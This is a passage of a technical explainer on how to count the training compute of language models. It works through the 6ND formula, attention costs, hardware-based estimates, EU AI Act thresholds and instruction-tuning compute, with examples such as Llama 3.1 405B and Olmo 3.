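# Tracing total training compute across pre-training, instruction tuning and preference training

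## Training compute and the stages of a model's training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023 governments have used it to identify models that need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses a lower figure, 10^23, as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. These obligations have applied since August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026. In the United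 States the best-known figure is 10^26, from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Each of these rules uses a single number, but developers train modern language models in several stages that differ in data and method. The starting model or part of the data may also come from another company. Calculating the total requires deciding which operations to count and then finding records of them, some of which may be held by a company that had no part in releasing the model.

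### Operations, parameters and tokens

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations performed per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the A100, an NVIDIA AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, so reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 A100s for a week or about a thousand for a year. Real training runs achieve only part of the top speed, so they need more chips or more time. A compute threshold treats the week-long and year-long runs alike because it counts total operations, regardless of speed.

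FLOP counts for the same training run can differ by about a factor of two, depending on how operations are counted. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of a multiplication followed immediately by an addition, and chips usually perform the pair as one instruction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, counts the pair as two FLOP in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, as chip makers do in their specifications. Some software tools that measure a model's operations count it as one. A developer who copied such a tool's output into a report without checking would state about half the true figure.

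Two quantities determine most of the total training compute. The first is the number of parameters, N. Parameters are the numbers that make up the model and that training changes. The second is the number of tokens, D, that the model processes in a given stage. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. If the developer runs the same text through the model twice, its tokens count twice.

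A "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so its N is the number of parameters active for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose name includes both figures, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. Its compute is therefore calculated with an N of 22 billion.

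### What one token costs

Developers rarely publish all the information needed for a full calculation, so the worked examples from here on use an invented model. It is a dense model with 100 billion parameters (N = 10^11) and is pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens (D = 1.5 × 10^13). The calculation adds up its training compute stage by stage, starting with pre-training.

Running a model on a token is called a forward pass. The token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters and adds up the products. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million parameters and needs about two million FLOP per token. Over all layers, the forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token, or 2 × 10^11 for the example model. A finished model performs only forward passes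 when it answers a user.

Training also needs a backward pass. After the forward pass, the training program compares the model's prediction with the correct token and computes an error. The backward pass then goes through the layers from last to first, calculating how a small change in each parameter would alter that error. Epoch AI divides this work into two calculations per layer. One gives the effect of the layer's parameters on the error, which the program uses to adjust them. The other gives the effect of the layer's inputs, which the program passes back to the previous layer. Each takes about as much compute as the layer's forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token. Updating the parameters adds very little compute, since the program does it once for a large batch of tokens.

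A token that the model learns from therefore costs 2N + 4N = 6N, or 6 × 10^11 FLOP for the example model. A stage that trains on D tokens costs

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute of that stage. The rule is not new. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an influential paper on how models improve with size, data and compute, already put the cost at 6N per training token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting such improvements, uses the same 2 for the forward pass and the same doubling for the backward pass, and adds a term for the length of the text.

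That extra term covers attention, the mechanism by which the model relates each token to the ones before it. The compute needed to compare tokens grows with the length of the text, but 2N omits it because the comparison uses no parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives the missing part of the forward pass as 2 × layers × text length × width, where width is the number of values that represent each token. In a standard design, the ratio of this term to 2N is the text length divided by twelve times the width. For a model of width 10,000, texts of 8,000 tokens add about 7 per cent to the 2N estimate, and texts of 131,000 tokens more than double it. The omission hardly matters for ordinary pre-training, but it could matter a lot if developers trained mainly on very long texts.

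Compute also departs from 6N when a developer freezes part of a model and trains only the rest, which is common when adapting an existing model. Freezing saves at most about a third of the compute, even when only 1 per cent of the parameters are trained. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A frozen parameter skips only one of the two backward calculations, because the program must still pass the error through its layer to reach other layers. It therefore takes four FLOP per token, compared with six for a trained parameter.

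Compute appeals to lawmakers partly because the basic sum is simple. The European Commission chose it because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily, so the law doesn't need a separate limit for each. The number is also available early. A developer knows the planned N and D before training begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Early estimates suit the EU law because, as the European Commission explains, providers must give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud companies could check the figure without seeing a model's design. They also note that compute tracks cost, so a high threshold leaves small firms alone. In 2024 they estimated that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in rented chips and 10^26 about $70 million.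 The most important reason is that models trained with more compute have tended to predict text better, and models that predict text better have tended to be more capable, though both relationships are loose. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk and want regulators to use it only as a first filter. How well it works as a filter depends partly on how complete the count is.

### From raw text to a finished model

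Pre-training starts with random parameters and a text dataset, typically trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. The model predicts each token from those before it, and the training program adjusts the parameters after every batch to make the correct token more likely. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage plausibly but makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

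Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the base model on example requests paired with good answers. People write some of these answers, and other models write many of them. As in pre-training, the model predicts tokens one by one, in this case the tokens of the answer, and the compute per training token is still 6N. The resulting model responds to a request by trying to fulfil it.

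Preference training makes a model more likely to give answers that people, or whatever stands in for them, tend to prefer. It starts from judgements of which answers are better, which are easier to collect than perfect answers. The two main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The main model then writes new answers, known as rollouts, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. DPO uses no reward model. It trains the main model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, as a baseline.

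Both methods involve auxiliary models, which help train the main model without being part of it. Erben and colleagues use Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, as a case study. The answers used to train it came partly from a pool of outside models, and the recipe calls for another capable model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, to grade them. The main model's N and D don't include the compute used by these other models.

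Reinforcement learning for reasoning, or reasoning RL, trains a model on whether its attempts succeed rather than on judgements of taste. It uses tasks whose results a program can verify, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming exercises with tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, often thousands of tokens long, and the training program reinforces the ones that succeed. The trained model works through a problem at length before it answers. Reasoning RL also spends compute on generating text, which pre-training doesn't need to do because its text already exists. The model must write the text it learns from, at 2N operations per token, and this includes attempts that the developer then discards.

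Instruction tuning, preference training and reasoning RL together make up post-training. Some developers divide the work differently, repeat stages or add others in between. *CWM* (2025), a report by a research team at Meta, describes a 32-billion-parameter coding model that went through pre-training, "mid-training", instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The mid-training data included 3 million records of an AI agent working on software projects, and the model learned to predict both what the agent did and how the computer responded. Mid-training compute is calculated the same way as pre-training compute, at 6N per token.

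The agent in those records ran on either Meta's Llama 3 70B or Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, and a smaller Qwen model wrote a further 75 million step-by-step descriptions of running programs. All of this is synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generated. Generating each token took a forward pass through another model, which Meta or Alibaba had already used compute to train. An estimate based on the new model's 32 billion parameters and the number of tokens it read leaves out the compute used both to generate the data and to train the models that generated it.

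## Pre-training: why it dominates and how its compute is estimated

For most language models so far, pre-training has used the great majority of training compute because it uses by far the most tokens. Any stage that trains the whole model in the ordinary way takes about 6N FLOP per token, whatever the source of the text. N stays the same from stage to stage, so compute in these stages is proportional to the number of tokens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which reports experiments on dense Qwen3 models, estimates compute this way. It multiplies 6N by the number of tokens for pre-training, and by the number of examples, their average length and the number of passes over them for instruction tuning.

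The share of any stage in the total follows from the same sum:

share of stage i = (k_i × D_i) / (k_1 × D_1 + k_2 × D_2 + …)

D_i is the number of tokens in stage i, and k_i is the number of FLOP used per token for each parameter of the main model. In ordinary training, k_i is 6. Generating the token first adds 2. If an auxiliary model also processes the token, its forward pass adds an amount proportional to its size, so a model half as large as the main one adds 1. N drops out because every stage trains the same model.

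Instruction data is tiny compared with web text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the average instruction example for Meta's Llama 3 models was 846 tokens long. A million such examples contain about 0.85 billion tokens, while the largest Llama 3 model processed 15.6 trillion in pre-training, some 18,000 times as many. Instruction tuning would need about 150 billion tokens, or roughly 180 million examples of that length, to make up even 1 per cent of the example model's compute. People can't write that many examples, although other models could generate them.

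Developers can put so much compute into pre-training because the text already exists and because they can predict fairly well what training on more of it will achieve. Meta trained many small models on compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and found the best model size for each budget. Extrapolating to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP gave a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. In Meta's fit, the best number of tokens grows with compute to the power 0.53, so a budget ten times larger needs about 3.4 times as many tokens and about three times as many parameters. No similar rule makes the supply of instruction examples grow with the model. Meta also trained its smaller models for much longer than this fit would give as optimal, because longer training improves a small model without increasing the compute needed to run it. This raises pre-training's share of total compute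 further.

Pre-training uses so much compute that a modest error in estimating it can exceed the compute used in a whole later stage. For the example model, a 10 per cent error in pre-training compute equals the compute needed for instruction tuning on 1.5 trillion tokens.

### Estimating from the architecture

The European Commission lets providers choose between two methods in its guidelines. The architecture-based method is the 6ND formula from the previous section, which needs only the model's design and the amount of data. For the example model, it gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10 per cent below the EU threshold of 10^25.

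Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is one of the few very large models whose developer has published enough to calculate its pre-training compute. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta reports the same figure.

That sum leaves out attention. Erben and colleagues include it and put the total at 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 per cent more. The ratio from the previous section, text length divided by twelve times the width, explains the difference. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4 per cent on texts of 8,192 tokens, which Meta used for most of pre-training, and about 67 per cent on texts of 131,072 tokens, which it used near the end. About 5 per cent of the tokens came in long texts, so the average addition is about 7 per cent. This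 estimate is slightly too high because Meta lengthened the texts in six steps and only the last reached the full length.

Careful estimates differ in how they count attention. In a benchmark of the same model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for training on one text of 8,192 tokens, 9 per cent more than 6N per token. Its formula includes comparisons of every token with every other token in the text. Some formulas count only comparisons with earlier tokens, about half the total, because a language model uses only those. At NVIDIA's rate, training on 15.6 trillion tokens would take 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

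Differences of this size rarely matter, but they grow with the length of the texts. The European Commission's guidelines recommend 6ND for "large" dense models and define a model as large if its number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the text length. This is a poor test of when 6ND stops working, because the text length should be compared with the model's width, not its number of parameters. Under the guidelines' definition, a model with a million parameters would count as large even for texts of a million tokens, on which attention would take far more compute than everything else.

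Wrong inputs cause bigger errors than leaving out the attention term. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens. The correct D is therefore about 10 trillion tokens, and the compute is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the dataset's size as D would give less than a hundredth of that.

Software that counts operations automatically isn't a safe substitute for the formula either. Epoch AI found that such tools can be very inaccurate, partly because they omit operations that their programmers didn't cover. For example, *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a tool called calflops had left out the multiplications in attention, so the researchers had to recalculate the compute of the affected training runs with their own formula.

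### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Peak FLOP/s is the chip's top speed listed in the maker's data sheet, and utilisation is the share of that speed that the run achieved. If a developer uses several types of chip, the European Commission's guidelines take an average of their top speeds, weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds up the results.

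Suppose the developer trained the example model on 10,000 H100s, NVIDIA chips that each have a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips together perform about 4.0 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day. They reach 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in about 26 days, so the two methods agree.

Suppose an outsider knows how many chips were used and for how many days, but has to guess the utilisation. A guess of 50 per cent gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, and a guess of 30 per cent gives 6.8 × 10^24, which is below it. Any guess above about 44 per cent puts the estimate above the threshold.

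All of these guesses at hardware utilisation would be reasonable. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical range for large training runs. The European Commission assumes 50 per cent in a worked example about an image model that took 200,000 hours on A100 chips, which gives about 10^23 FLOP, right at the Commission's rough threshold for general-purpose models. At 30 per cent, the same chip-hours would give 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

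Utilisation is well below 100 per cent because chips are idle much of the time, waiting for data from memory, results from other chips, or earlier steps of the calculation to finish. Meta's researchers achieved 43 per cent on 8,192 H100s and 41 per cent on 16,384, falling to 38 per cent when they trained on long texts. NVIDIA reached about 54 per cent with the same model design and type of chip, using 2,304 of them. Utilisation therefore can't be determined from the model and chip alone.

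Hardware use provides another check on the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. According to Meta's model card, training took 30.84 million H100-hours, which equals 16,384 chips running for about 78 days. At 989 trillion FLOP/s and 40 per cent utilisation, this comes to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 16 per cent more than 6ND. Part of the gap is probably time when the chips did no useful training. Meta reports only that more than 90 per cent of the time was effective. If the true figure was close to 90 per cent, and the 40 per cent utilisation applies only to effective time, the estimate falls to about 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The model card also doesn't specify whether the hours include post-training.

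| Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, simple | 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Architecture, with attention (Erben and colleagues) | As above, plus attention on short and long texts | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Architecture, NVIDIA's rate | 2.17 × 10^16 per 8,192 tokens | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, all hours | 30.84 million hours at 40 per cent | 4.4 × 10^25 |
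| Hardware, effective hours only | 90 per cent of those hours at 40 per cent | 4.0 × 10^25 |

Architecture-based and hardware-based estimates are often not independent, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Developers usually report model FLOP utilisation, which is the FLOP that the architecture requires divided by the FLOP that the chips could have performed at top speed in the same time. Multiplying this figure by the number of chips, the training time in seconds and each chip's top speed returns the architecture-based count, including any mistake in it. A hardware-based estimate is an independent check only if the utilisation figure comes from another source, such as the chips' own counters or experience with similar runs. Anyone comparing the two estimates to detect misreporting would therefore need to know where the utilisation figure came from.

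### How closely the two methods agree

The broadest comparison covers 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough to use both methods. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a twofold gap was not unusual. The estimates still rose and fell together, with an R² of 0.897 (1 would be a perfect fit). They suggest that regulators use the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, this mean is within about 18 per cent of each.

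That is good enough to distinguish a model of 10^24 FLOP from one of 10^25, but not to determine which side of a threshold a model is on when it is close to it. If the hardware-based estimate for the example model were 1.4 times higher than 9.0 × 10^24, it would be 1.26 × 10^25, and the geometric mean of the two estimates would be 1.06 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. If it were 1.4 times lower, the mean would be 7.6 × 10^24.

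Experts disagree about which method to prefer. Epoch AI counts operations from the architecture whenever it has the information, because with the hardware-based method it usually has to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method for regulation. It works for any training technique, and it requires developers to reveal less about their models and data, which they often regard as trade secrets. Much of the disagreement arises because Epoch AI mostly makes its estimates from outside, while a developer can measure its own utilisation.

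The architecture-based method has a clear advantage for tracing compute by training stage, though, because its sum has a separate term for each stage, with its own N and D. Records of chip use show how long a cluster was busy, but they can't separate two programs that ran on the same chip at the same time, and they miss work done on another company's hardware. A developer who wants hardware-based figures for each stage has to log the stages separately from the start.

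Some developers disclose so little that neither method works. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. It takes models whose compute it knows, fits curves relating their compute to their scores on many tests, and uses those curves to estimate the new model's compute. Epoch AI grades all its estimates by confidence. Nine times out of ten, it expects a "confident" estimate to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of 10^25 therefore has a range of about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of training.

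### Where the count blurs

#### Mixture-of-experts

Using total instead of active parameters as N in 6ND can overstate a mixture-of-experts model's training compute more than tenfold. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to compute accounting, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the estimate would be 18 times too high. The hardware-based method avoids this mistake because the chips perform only the operations that the active parameters require. An outsider who knows the total but not the active number has no good way to use the architecture-based method.

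Some chips can also skip individual parameters that are zero. NVIDIA's version works on small blocks in which half the parameters are zero, and Erben and colleagues count only the operations on the other half. Data sheets list a separate, higher top speed for this mode. Using that speed to estimate the compute of an ordinary training run would roughly double the result.

#### Number formats

Training programs can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed. An H100's top speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. The European Commission counts every operation equally regardless of format, so the choice of format should not affect the total compute. In NVIDIA's benchmark on 2,304 chips, a training step took 17.7 seconds in BF16 and 11.2 seconds in FP8 for the same number of FLOP.

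The hardware-based method gives the wrong total if the estimator uses the chip's top speed for the wrong number format. If an FP8 run achieved 43 per cent utilisation, an estimator who used the top speed for BF16 would get half the true total. If a developer changes format during training, each part needs its own calculation. For programs that share a chip but use different formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the top speed for the smallest format, even though the result may be too high.

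At extremely low precision, it is unclear what should count as a FLOP. BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in about one bit, replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the formula for such a model could fall from 6ND to as little as 0.16ND. But they base the lower figure on the energy the operations use, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that counts all operations equally. With the example model's N and D, 6ND would give 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and 0.16ND would give 2.4 × 10^23.

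#### Recomputed activations

During the forward pass, the training program normally stores intermediate results, called activations, because the backward pass needs them. If memory is short, it can delete them and recalculate them during the backward pass. This takes up to one extra forward pass, which raises the compute per token from 6N towards 8N FLOP, as *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* explains. For the example model, it could add 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25.

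The European Commission lets providers leave out the recomputation of activations, which 6ND and model FLOP utilisation already exclude. The chips' own counters include it, since they record every operation the chips perform. An independent measurement of utilisation may therefore include work that EU law doesn't require providers to count, and the provider would have to subtract it. Llama 3.1 405B largely avoids this problem because Meta trained it on sequences of 8,192 tokens without recomputing activations.

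#### Restarts

Large training runs often break down. Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of pre-training, 419 of them unplanned, mostly because of faulty hardware. After a failure, training restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since. Chip-hours include this repeated work, but D does not if it is the length of the planned run.

Hardware failures usually have little effect on the total. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures reduced utilisation in Llama 3's training by about 1 per cent. They expect a failure about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so they would let developers report averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip. Idle time matters more than repeated work. A developer who multiplies all reserved chip-hours by the utilisation measured during training will overstate compute, as the two hardware-based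 estimates for Llama 3.1 405B show.

#### Mid-training and long texts

Pre-training also has no clear end. Meta's researchers divided theirs into three phases, with most of the tokens in the first. In the second, about 800 billion tokens long, they gradually lengthened the texts so that the model could handle long documents. This phase used about 5 per cent of the tokens but up to 8 per cent of the compute, because attention takes more compute per token on longer texts. In the last phase, which they report as only 40 million tokens, they used more high-quality data and reduced the learning rate to zero, then averaged several saved copies of the model from this phase.

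Meta called all three phases pre-training, but its team behind the coding model CWM called a phase between pre-training and instruction tuning mid-training. No technical test separates pre-training from mid-training, since the model is still predicting the next token and the compute per token is still 6N plus attention. The usual signs of a new phase are different data, longer texts and smaller adjustments to the model's weights, but these can change within pre-training too. Meta changed the mix of data several times during the first of its three phases, adding more mathematics, more recent web pages and more text in languages other than English.

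Mid-training can also come after instruction tuning. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built from Qwen3.5-397B, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and to reason. Thomson Reuters then put it through mid-training and another round of post-training, updating all of its parameters.

These labels don't affect a total that includes every stage, but they do affect a published figure for pre-training alone or a breakdown by stage. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column of its database, based on the developer's own description or clear evidence that a distinct phase began with a pre-trained model. The database could therefore record the same work differently for two developers. The example model is 10^24 FLOP below the EU threshold, so about 1.7 trillion tokens of mid-training would take it over. Its developer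 could still correctly publish a pre-training figure of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

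## Instruction tuning: a small amount of compute, loosely recorded

Where developers have published token counts, instruction tuning usually takes less than 2 per cent as much compute as pre-training. Most of the uncertainty in the 6ND estimate is in D, the number of tokens the model processed, because developers tend to report examples, training steps or dataset sizes for this stage instead.

### One run, from examples to FLOP

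Suppose the developer of the example model collects 5 million examples that average 1,000 tokens each, including the request. Two passes over these 5 billion tokens give D = 10^10. The compute is 6 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.07 per cent of pre-training. At the same utilisation, this would take the 10,000 H100s from the previous section about 25 minutes.

The requests count towards D even though the model isn't learning to write them. Developers usually "mask" the request, which means that the training program calculates an error only for the tokens of the answer. But the model has to process the request to predict the answer, so every request token goes through a full forward pass. The request tokens also go through the backward pass, because each answer token draws on them through attention and the program has to trace its error back through the layers that processed them. A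 masked token therefore takes about 6N operations, the same as an unmasked one.

Masked tokens can outnumber the rest. Of the 846 tokens in Meta's average instruction example, 536 were the request and earlier turns of the conversation, and 310 were the final answer. A developer who counted only final answers would report 37 per cent of the compute actually used.

Masking rules can also change how often the model processes the same text. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model with 2.5 billion active parameters from the software company JetBrains. JetBrains tuned two versions from the same base model. For the Instruct version, every reply in a conversation contributed to the error, so one pass covered them all. For the Thinking version, which reasons before it answers, only the last reply contributed, so JetBrains turned each long conversation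 into up to five examples, each ending at a different reply. With five exchanges of 200 tokens each, the first method processes 1,000 tokens and the second processes 200 + 400 + 600 + 800 + 1,000 = 3,000.

JetBrains also joined examples into sequences of 131,072 tokens, a length at which attention can take more compute than the operations on the parameters. In seven of the model's 28 layers, a token can attend to everything before it in the sequence. Attention would add about 150 per cent to the 6N estimate if tokens could attend to unrelated examples, but much less if the program kept the joined examples apart.

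### The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says instruction tuning took 8,500 to 9,000 steps but omits the batch size, the number of examples in each step. Erben and colleagues made what they call an educated guess, assuming 9,000 steps, 16,000 examples per batch and 1,000 tokens per example. They based the batch size on pre-training, where a batch held 16 million tokens. These assumptions give 144 billion tokens. At 6 × 405 billion FLOP per token, the compute is 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1 per cent of pre-training compute.

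Two of the three inputs hardly affect the result. Using Meta's average of 846 tokens lowers it to 3.0 × 10^23, and using 8,500 steps lowers it by another 6 per cent. The batch size matters far more, and nothing in Meta's account of instruction tuning supports the figure of 16,000. With 1,000 examples per batch, the compute would be 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.06 per cent of pre-training.

Meta's description of its data allows a rough check of Erben and colleagues' estimate. Meta generated 2.7 million coding examples for instruction tuning, and code made up 14.9 per cent of the examples in the mix. If the 2.7 million were nearly all the coding examples, the whole mix had about 18 million examples, or 15 billion tokens. One pass over it would take 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.1 per cent of pre-training. A batch of 16,000 would mean about eight passes, which seems unlikely for the whole mix because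 Meta repeated some high-quality sources several times but used only part of others. The mix could have been larger if it included many other coding examples, but a single run still probably took less compute than Erben and colleagues estimated.

Repeated runs, on the other hand, could raise the estimate. Meta ran the full post-training cycle six times, collecting new data each time. Six runs of 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP would come to 2.1 × 10^24, or 5.5 per cent of pre-training compute. But Meta describes instruction tuning as starting from the pre-trained model, which suggests that the earlier rounds mostly served to produce better data for the last one. At each stage, Meta also averaged the parameters of several models trained with different data or settings. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to train every model in the average, but Meta doesn't say how many there were.

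### What open models report

Davidson, Denain and colleagues had already estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Some recent models exceed that, partly because their examples include long written-out reasoning. JetBrains used about 47 billion tokens to tune the Instruct version of its model and 167 billion for the Thinking version, counting three passes over the data in each case. Pre-training used 10.65 trillion tokens.

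Published figures don't always make the number of passes so clear. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures chip use at each stage for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it lists two tuning runs on reasoning examples, each at about 22 billion tokens and about 9,000 H100-hours. The developers then merged the two results into one model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the model's main pre-training phase at 5.5 trillion tokens. Together, the two runs come to 0.8 per cent of pre-training by tokens, but 1.7 per cent by chip-hours.

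Two passes over the data would explain most of this gap. Each chip would then have processed about 4.9 million tokens an hour, close to the 5.2 million in pre-training. With one pass, the rate would have been less than half that of pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3's post-training, almost exactly twice the 22.7 billion that Morrison and colleagues list for tuning the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning examples. Lower utilisation or longer texts could also explain the gap, and the smaller model's chip-hours fit two passes less well. If there were two passes, using 22 billion as D would underestimate the compute of each run by half.

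*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* also covers SmolLM3, a small open model trained on 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training. Its post-training figure of 37.5 billion tokens counts only unique tokens, so it excludes any repeated passes.

| Model | Pre-training tokens | Instruction-tuning tokens | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 15 trillion | 10 billion | 0.07% |
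| SmolLM3 | 11.2 trillion | 37.5 billion unique, all post-training | 0.3% before repeats |
| Mellum 2 Instruct | 10.65 trillion | 47 billion | 0.4% |
| Mellum 2 Thinking | 10.65 trillion | 167 billion | 1.6% |
| Olmo 3 32B, reasoning examples | 5.5 trillion | 44 billion, or 88 billion with two passes | 0.8% or 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, guessed batch size | 15.6 trillion | 144 billion | 0.9% |

A small share of compute can still greatly improve a model's abilities. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a school mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning that used about 2 per cent as much compute as its original training. The developers had prepared special data for this kind of task, so the gain doesn't show that the model improved as much on others.

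### Frozen parameters and adapters

Developers often avoid changing the whole model during instruction tuning, most commonly by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original parameters, adds a small "adapter" made of two thin grids of new parameters to each layer, and trains only the adapters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest possible adapters have about 3 million parameters in total, or 0.04 per cent of the model's 8 billion.

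Like other methods that freeze parameters, LoRA reduces the compute by only about a third. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, calculates the reduction for a layer with d inputs and d outputs. Ordinary training takes d² multiplications per token for the forward pass and d² for each of the two backward calculations. LoRA replaces only the backward calculation that determines how to change the layer's parameters, using a much smaller one for the adapter. The total falls from 3d² to 2d² + 6dr, where r is the adapter's rank, the width of its narrow side. For a layer with d = 10,000 and r = 16, that is 67 per cent of the original. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) gives the same ratio of about two to three.

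Erben and colleagues give a formula for any partly frozen model:

C = (4 × all parameters + 2 × trained parameters) × D

If the developer of the example model used small adapters, instruction tuning would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^21. Counting only the trained parameters as N would make the estimate far too low. If the adapters had 40 million parameters, 6ND would give 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the true figure.

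The formula assumes that the trained parameters are spread through the model, as they usually are with LoRA. The saving can exceed a third if the developer trains only the last few layers, because the backward pass can then stop before the earlier, frozen layers, which need only a forward pass at two FLOP per parameter.

Developers use LoRA mainly because it saves memory. Thinking Machines estimates that training all of a model's parameters usually takes about ten times as many chips as running it, because the program must store several extra numbers for each parameter. Training with LoRA takes only slightly more hardware than running the model. In the company's experiments, models trained with LoRA learned as well as fully trained ones on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, but learned less efficiently when the dataset was too large for the adapter. A developer with a very large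 instruction dataset therefore has a reason to train all the parameters.

### Why the records are poor

Pre-training is usually one long, expensive run that a developer plans and monitors closely, whereas instruction tuning is a series of short runs, most of which the developer discards. Ettinger and colleagues tuned the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with four different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), using 256 chips for 36 hours each time, and merged the results of two runs to make the final model. The rules that Erben and colleagues propose would count those two runs but not the discarded ones, so a correct total depends on knowing which runs went into the released model.

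Morrison and colleagues recorded about 300,000 chip-hours of instruction tuning across the Olmo 3 family, but only 21,000 went into the final runs. For every chip-hour that contributed to a released model, the developers used about 13 on experiments, compared with only about two in pre-training. A developer who estimated the final runs' compute from chip-hours for the whole stage would overstate it about fourteenfold, even with the right utilisation.

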